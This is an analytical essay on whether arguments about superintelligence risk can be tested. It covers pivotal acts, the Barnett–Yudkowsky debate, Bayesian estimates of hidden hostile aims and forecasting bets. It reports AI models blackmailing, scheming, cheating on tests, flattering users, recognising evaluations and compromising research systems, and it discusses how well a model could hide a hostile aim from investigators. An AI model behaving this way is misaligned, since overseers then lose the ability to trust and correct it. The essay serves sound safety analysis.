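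Nobody can yet write "this AI is honest" or "this AI won't seek power" in a form that can be formally verified for a large language model. Longterm Wiki reports that the neural networks verified so far are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, and that the proofs cover limited properties, such as whether a small change to the input can change the answer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports further work on formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

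Proofs could still help with automated alignment research. If people could prove that the software confining an AI has no security holes of a certain kind, they could give more work to an AI they don't fully trust. As with the one-time pad, such a proof wouldn't stop the AI from persuading somebody to let it out.

### One act that ends the danger

A more drastic proposal is to use AI for a single task that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that builds nanotechnology to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, though he says he wouldn't recommend it. The developers would only have to get the AI to do one task safely and then stop, rather than align it with everything people value.

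The ordering problem is most severe here. An AI that can disable computers all over the world is probably strong enough to take over, so its developers would need to have already aligned a very dangerous system. The plan would also be hard to check. As Christiano describes his view, Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify a pivotal act that an AI proposed. They might be as unable to evaluate it as the 11th-century builder with the sketch of an air conditioner. They would also get only one attempt at destroying every GPU, whereas in ordinary research they can reject hundreds of proposals and test the others on a small scale.

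Christiano agrees that people couldn't control an extremely powerful misaligned AI, but thinks the search for a pivotal act is a mistake. Aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, none of which has to be decisive alone. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate that misaligned AI is dangerous, and take up opportunities that a misaligned AI could otherwise use to grow. He also thinks Yudkowsky badly underestimates how governments would react. A company able to destroy everyone's chips could impose whatever else it liked, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be difficult and historically unusual, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive.

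His objection to the politics is convincing, because asking governments to pass a law is better than a plan that requires a company to overpower all of them in secret. The gradual approach has weaknesses too. Research by careful developers doesn't stop careless ones, and Christiano's smaller measures need time to work.

OpenAI's experience this summer suggests that gaining that time may be hard. After its agents compromised some of its own research systems in July, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its strongest model, Astra, and the computing power that researchers devoted to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. The researchers shifted work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

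## Whether the arguments can be tested

Critics often call claims about superintelligence unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. People use the word for three different complaints, and a claim can deserve one without the others.

Critics sometimes object that a claim predicts nothing observable before the decisive event, but this makes the claim suspect only if the theory behind it has no other support. Nobody has watched a ten-kilometre asteroid hit a city, but we can say roughly what it would do because the physics involved has passed many other tests.

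A worse fault is for an argument to fit every possible observation. If someone concludes that an AI is dangerous when it misbehaves, and that it is hiding the danger when it behaves well, nothing it does could change their mind.

Other claims can't be shown to be false because their terms are too vague, which was Kruel's complaint about "intelligence". If nobody has said what "alien motives" or "solving alignment" would look like, almost any result can be counted as either. Defining the terms fixes this problem but not the other two.

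### Newton and the iPhone

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to arguments that rely on imaginary technology. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present day and handing him an iPhone. The phone plays church music, shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, does arithmetic very quickly and lets him talk to people anywhere in the world. Newton couldn't explain how the phone works, because he lived long before anyone understood electricity. He also couldn't tell what it was unable to do. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he might not guess that it needs recharging, since a prism works forever.

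Brooks thinks people treat artificial general intelligence the same way. They tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies, "That is not an argument." Nobody knew how to build such a system, so people could attribute any power to it, and he concluded that such arguments rest on faith.

In Brooks's example, Newton is handed a smartphone, and he would have learned within a day or two that its battery runs out. People arguing about a machine that nobody has built can't test it this way, so Brooks is right to distrust anyone who names no limits. But Newton would have been as wrong to insist that the phone couldn't carry his voice to Australia as to assume that it never needed charging. If we don't know a technology's limits, we have no more reason to assume they are low than high. Someone who appeals to superintelligent capability can answer Brooks by naming things a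 superintelligence could not do, such as break a properly used one-time pad, and by giving separate reasons for each thing it supposedly could do.

Brooks also predicted that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would appear long before any evil superintelligence, and merely grumpy or annoying ones before those, so people would have time to adapt. Today's models, which cheat on tests and have blackmailed fictional executives, fit this prediction quite well. They also fit Yudkowsky's view, since he expects warning signs and doubts that developers will learn enough from them. The arrival of badly behaved but weak machines therefore doesn't help us choose between the two views.

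### The coworker's cookies

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest recent version of the charge that the arguments can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to eventually automate all valuable work. They were responding to a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods give AIs strange preferences that nobody intended, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

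Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about the AIs we have. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use current AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence. An AI's insistence that it is friendly tells us little about what it wants, because its developers kept training it until it said so. Many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of them would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

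Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would condemn anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everybody. One could even claim that most possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous, but the plot is implausible without specific evidence of murderous intent.

The cookies are almost no evidence of a coworker's intentions, because a poisoner would bring them too. You eat them because you know from a lifetime among people that poisoners are extremely rare. The analogy therefore works only if hidden hostile aims are about as rare in AIs as in coworkers, which is what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares can't win that dispute by listing possible goals either, because a list doesn't show how often training produces each one.

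The essay's other main charge is that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact". Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models existed. Barnett and colleagues say that the two didn't foresee these models or predict that AIs this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly, and that when new evidence seemed to count against them, they said their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues don't claim to know whether the two were reinterpreting their old claims or had made them too vague to be proven wrong. They compare the theory to theology, and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which is false but at least starts from observations.

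The earlier dispute over whether MIRI had expected AIs to have trouble identifying human values partly supports this. Both sides could quote old texts in their favour, as one would expect if the original claims were vague. But Yudkowsky expected AI to master language much later than it did, and that prediction was clear enough to be proved wrong.

### Six cases, two theories

Yudkowsky and Soares also give evidence from existing systems. The online companion to their book lists six cases:

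- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to let a person die in a scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering its users after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

They think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases, while the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice does not.

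Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is distinctly human. Hitler was a person, and people blackmail, cheat and flatter each other. The behaviour is also rare, so they conclude that "human drives" explain it better.

The cases count against the idea that making AIs nice is easy. But they don't show whether AIs' drives are alien or human, because neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. One critic of the essay proposed better candidates for alien behaviour, including models becoming preoccupied with spirals, and conversations between two Claude models drifting into something like spiritual bliss. But the critic also chose these examples after they had happened. A fair test would require specifying the strange behaviour first and then looking for it in new models.

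In replies to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers raised several other objections. One thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims might be disastrous too. Another answered that this was a separate argument, which would need its own evidence about how often human-like AIs are ruthless, because the book's near-certainty about alien AIs wouldn't apply to them.

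Some readers objected to the demand for experiments. They argued that being able to describe a deceptive strategy that current models are too weak to carry out is already a reason to worry about stronger ones, and that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, people often dismiss the setup as artificial. Logic can predict things that no one has observed. A commenter on a different essay mentioned that at least two people had calculated how the Chernobyl reactor could explode, in the circumstances in which it later did. But they could start from well-tested physics, and we have no comparable theory of how training affects an AI's motives.

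The two sides also disagree about how much control training gives developers. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor model for training. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network. They think this makes an AI's behaviour about as predictable as that of a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, who will almost certainly come to condemn it too. One reader replied that developers reach the connections only through a scoring rule and a short update procedure, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to change every connection doesn't help developers much if they don't know which changes would produce the motives they want.

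Another reader wished the essay had attacked the best version of the argument instead of the one in the book. But critics can reasonably expect a book to contain its authors' best case. If defenders answer every criticism of one version by saying that a stronger version exists elsewhere, nobody can test the argument.

A prediction earns little credit if everyone in the field would have made it. Another reader denied that Yudkowsky deserved credit for predicting that AIs would game their goals, because researchers had already seen it happen. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for heading towards a target but not penalized for heading away, so it rode in circles.

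Several people also traded accusations of financial bias. Mechanize profits if AI advances quickly, and MIRI depends on donors who fear it. Barnett replied that he had formed his views before starting the company, and Yudkowsky replied that he had changed MIRI's mission twice when he changed his mind. None of this is evidence about whether either side's predictions are right.

### What good behaviour is worth

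Probability theory can show how much good behaviour should reassure us. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an AI has a hidden hostile aim. An AI without one behaves well in a given test 99% of the time, and an AI with one behaves well with probability *h*, which measures how good it is at hiding. If the AI behaves well, the chance that it has a hidden aim becomes

0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.8 × 0.99).

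This is about 11% for a poor hider, which behaves well only half the time, and about 19% for a nearly perfect hider, which behaves well 95% of the time. In the second case, you learn almost nothing from the test.

You also learn less from bad behaviour when the AI is good at hiding. If the AI fails the test, the chance that it has a hidden aim rises to about 93% for the poor hider but only 56% for the nearly perfect one. At *h* = 0.99, an AI with a hidden aim behaves exactly like one without, so the chance stays at 20% whether it passes or fails. The more skill at hiding you assume, the less you can learn from either good or bad behaviour.

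Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat a rare incident as much stronger evidence than an ordinary friendly conversation. But they can't count incidents in their favour and give quiet results no weight at all. With the nearly perfect hider, you should expect good behaviour 98.2% of the time and bad behaviour 1.8% of the time, and the possible conclusions have to average out to where you started:

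0.982 × 19.3% + 0.018 × 55.6% ≈ 20%.

If bad behaviour would make you more worried, good behaviour has to make you at least slightly less worried.

Small reassurances can also add up. After ten independent tests with good results, the chance of a hidden aim falls to about 14% for the nearly perfect hider and 0.03% for the poor one. Barnett and colleagues' millions of daily conversations would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent, but an AI that is waiting until it can win would behave well in all of them for the same reason. Another million conversations would therefore add little evidence about such an AI, though a different kind of test might add a lot.

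Nobody knows how well an AI would hide a hostile aim. If the poor hider and the nearly perfect one are equally likely, one good test result lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 20% to about 15%, but raises the chance that any hidden aim belongs to the better hider from 50% to 66%. A good result can therefore make it less likely that there is a hidden aim, but also less likely that the same test would find one if it exists.

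### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for thinking that tests on today's AIs can't settle the matter. They divide the future into a period before AI can kill everyone, when people can still correct it, and a period after, when it must never try because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but those ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

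Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses space probes and a war to illustrate the problem. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander so that engineers could fix it by sending software updates from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This cut off the link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

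NASA lost Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars in 1993. Fuel vapours had probably leaked during its 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics well, but they couldn't reproduce the whole flight on Earth. Similarly, France drew on its experience of the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, and had no chance to rebuild its defences after Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940.

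Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier attempts but argues that they may not learn enough. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between before and after. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect a long period in which AIs are in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and in which people can find and fix problems. They say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons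 don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer.

In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the book argued that gradual progress still leaves a gap between failures people can study and a failure that "kills the observer". Another participant in the debate pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions don't always matter, so someone has to show that these do.

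The disagreement is about quantities. Christiano and Carlsmith both stress that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied it. One reader of *Irretrievability* concluded that everyone agrees some lessons will carry over to stronger AIs, and that nothing in the essay could establish how many. Another suggested comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast people can correct it. Engineers can measure both for existing AIs by recording how long a fault goes unnoticed and how long it takes to fix.

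Someone else asked whether the AI would also have only one try at taking over. A commenter had noted that both sides in a war get one try, yet one often wins because it only has to blunder less than the other. Having one try makes a problem harder but doesn't determine the odds, which depend on how well people prepare and how much they would learn from a failed takeover.

### Testing the claims on weaker systems

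A Lawfare review of the book says that its thesis depends on three questions that the book doesn't settle and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Experiments on today's models can provide some evidence about the first and third questions, but little about the second.

To hide an aim throughout its training, an AI has to recognise tests and understand that training could change it. Both abilities are starting to appear. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research found that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape future models.

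Neither finding shows that a model has a hostile aim. A helpful AI will also get better at noticing tests as it becomes more capable, and GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. In the calculation above, the findings are better evidence for a higher *h* than for a higher starting probability. They still make good behaviour less reassuring.

Developers can estimate *h*, the chance that investigators miss a hidden aim, by experiment. They can train some models to have a hidden aim and ask investigators to identify those models without being told which they are. If the investigators miss 10 out of 100, *h* is about 0.1, and finding nothing in a new model lowers the chance that it has a hidden aim from 20% to about 2.5%. If they miss 95, finding nothing lowers it only to 19%. Aims that developers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident,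 so the real *h* could be higher.

Someone who believes that models have hidden aims could predict that models will misbehave more when they think nobody is watching, and that this difference will grow as they become more capable. If several generations of models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test, the believer should become less confident. Replying that the models must have recognized even the disguised tests would protect the belief from any result of this kind.

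Developers can also test how well safety lessons transfer from one model to the next. Before training a new model, they could write down what their tests on the old one imply about it, then check those predictions against the new model's behavior. If the predictions keep succeeding across large jumps in capability, Yudkowsky's claim that the final jump is different becomes harder to defend, though he could still say that none of the earlier models had a chance to overpower humanity. If the predictions keep failing, the claim that developers can make AI safe by iterating becomes the weaker position.

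### The record of predictions

In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky had a series of long online discussions with Christiano and another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo. Christiano expected AI to change the world gradually, if quickly, and was frustrated that Yudkowsky treated past surprises such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as victories for his own view. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI or technology. Yudkowsky thought betting would be difficult because both of them extrapolated current trends in the short run and disagreed mainly about how the trends would end.

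AlphaGo shows why it's better to make predictions beforehand. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of the trend. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 rating points a year, and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of ordinary progress in about five, so he raised his estimate to around ten years. Yudkowsky worried that people could always pick a measure afterwards that made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but they still disagreed about what the jump implied for AI as a whole.

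They did find one clean bet, which Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, sets out. Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. You can score such a disagreement by comparing the probabilities that the two people gave to what actually happened. A gold would earn Yudkowsky

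log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

which would double his weight relative to Christiano's if people had trusted them equally. No gold would earn Christiano log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later agreed that observers needn't change their minds this much, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI hadn't officially entered. Some readers had questions about the bet's exact terms, but Yudkowsky had clearly made the better forecast.

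The IMO result is modest evidence that AI can progress faster than a careful gradualist expects, but it is no evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. Yudkowsky had also put the chance of a gold below 50%.

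Christiano had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could lose heavily. They found no clean example that would be settled before the world was about to end. They do disagree about economic growth. Christiano expects AI to make the world economy grow extremely fast for several years first, while Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary growth until everyone dies. Christiano offered odds on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the end was already near.

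People who expect disaster can bet on it by taking the money first. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader suggested receiving $1,000 now and paying back twice as much, plus interest, in 2035 if life was still normal. The other side calculated that it would need about 2.6 times its money back to make up for lost investment returns and the risk that the first reader wouldn't pay. Such bets at least make people say how confident they are.

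Some forecasters who expected slow progress have been badly wrong. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, predicted that AI would score 30% on a standard set of mathematics problems by July 2025. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes a post in which he says he had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Claims that AI can't do something have often proved wrong since Poe's argument about chess. Brooks wrote in a 2017 article that programs able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not possibly answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. This was true of those programs, but chatbots now answer such questions easily. He also called the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, an isolated event and said nobody should expect such successes to continue on a regular schedule, which now looks wrong.

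However, Brooks does what he asks of others. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a section on what surprised him and what he missed. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he retired most of the list, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

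In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another well-known sceptic, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He predicts that artificial general intelligence won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, but adds that few people would publicly disagree. Under the scoring rule above, a forecast that everyone shares scores nothing even if it comes true. The prediction also depends on a definition of "general intelligence", which people on both sides can adjust once they see the results.

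In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky complained about people who keep saying that AI won't do something in the next five, ten or twenty years. They are right in most years, because any given breakthrough happens only once, but they often say the same thing until shortly before it happens. He thought people could usually rule out an advance only about two years ahead. This is a good warning about confident denials, but a prediction of doom can be hard to test for a similar reason, because its supporters can respond to each year without a catastrophe by saying that it is still coming.

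Dates and probabilities make it easier to test a forecast and to judge the forecaster. Christiano's warning of a high risk of an AI takeover by late 2029 has a date but no probability. If he meant 30% and a sceptic says 1%, three years without a takeover would be log₂(0.99 / 0.70), or half a bit, of evidence in the sceptic's favour. That is too little to refute Christiano, but several such forecasts could show whose judgement to trust.

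### "Future AI will solve it"

The hope that AI will solve alignment can have all three faults. Someone who expects a superintelligence to find the answer needn't predict anything about today's models. They can treat good alignment research by current models as evidence that the plan is working, and poor research as evidence that the models aren't clever enough yet. "Solve alignment" can also mean anything from raising a score on ten known flaws to guaranteeing that no future AI will seize power.

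Barnett and colleagues' confidence in gradual improvement has a similar weakness. They can count a model's good behaviour as evidence that iteration works, and they can also count bad behaviour that developers then patch. To make the claim testable, they would have to name a result that would count against it, such as a fault that keeps coming back after repeated patches, or a patch that stops the bad behaviour in tests but not elsewhere.

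Success on an easy test should also move us very little. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that automated research will eventually make superintelligence safe. You expect AI agents to do well on small, well-defined alignment problems with probability 0.9 if it will, and 0.8 if it won't, since small problems are easier in either case. When the agents do well, your estimate should rise only to

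0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

A better test is one the agents would probably fail if the plan were hopeless. Carlsmith's idea of planting errors in papers could provide such a test, if researchers announced beforehand what share of the errors the AI must find.

OpenAI's 2023 plan set a deadline of 2027 for solving the alignment problem. The team responsible for the plan no longer exists, but anyone can still check that year whether the problem has been solved. A promise that a later AI will solve it has no deadline unless the person making the promise sets one.
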